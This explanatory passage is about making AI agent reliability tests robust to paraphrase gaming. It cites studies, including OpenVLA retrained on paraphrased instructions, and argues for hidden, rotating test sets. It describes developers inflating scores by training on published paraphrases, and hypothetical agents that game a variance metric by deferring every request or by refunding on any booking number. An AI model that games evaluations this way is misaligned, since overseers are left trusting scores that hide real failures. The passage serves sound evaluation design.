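A minimum score gives developers a reason to raise their agents' scores by any available means. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could improve reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures, creating a false sense of security. Developers can easily do this when paraphrases are published, by adding them to a model's training data.

Training on paraphrases is legitimate in itself, and it worked well in the robot study. OpenVLA had been trained on only one wording for each task, and a single paraphrase lowered its success rate by 38 percentage points, from 85.6% to 47.6%. After Li and colleagues trained it further on the same demonstrations with paraphrased instructions, a paraphrase made almost no difference (a gain of 2 points). A copy that received the same extra training with only the original wordings still lost 32 points, so the improvement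 came from the paraphrases rather than the extra training.

Two further checks showed that the model had learned something general, because it handled phrasings that the researchers had withheld from training and still depended on the instruction as much as before. A public set of paraphrases can't provide the first check, since a model that has memorised the set would score the same as one that understands new phrasings.

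Testers need to keep some wordings secret. They should also withhold some types of change entirely, as Zhou and colleagues did with errors that follow a tool call, to see whether an improvement carries over to changes the model hasn't practised. For comparisons between companies, Hsu and colleagues propose that an independent assessor run every agent on a hidden set of scenarios that changes regularly. This takes more work than using a fixed public set, because people have to check that the wordings in each new batch mean the same thing. Scores from different batches aren't directly comparable unless some agents attempt both.

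The score can also reward the wrong behaviour. An agent that hands every request to a human colleague has a wording variance of zero, so any limit on variance needs to be paired with a minimum success rate. An agent could also learn to cancel and refund whenever a message contains a booking number. It would then pass every paraphrase of the refund request. Some of the hidden requests should therefore look like paraphrases but require a different result, such as "Please don't cancel booking 4471, just tell me what the refund would be."
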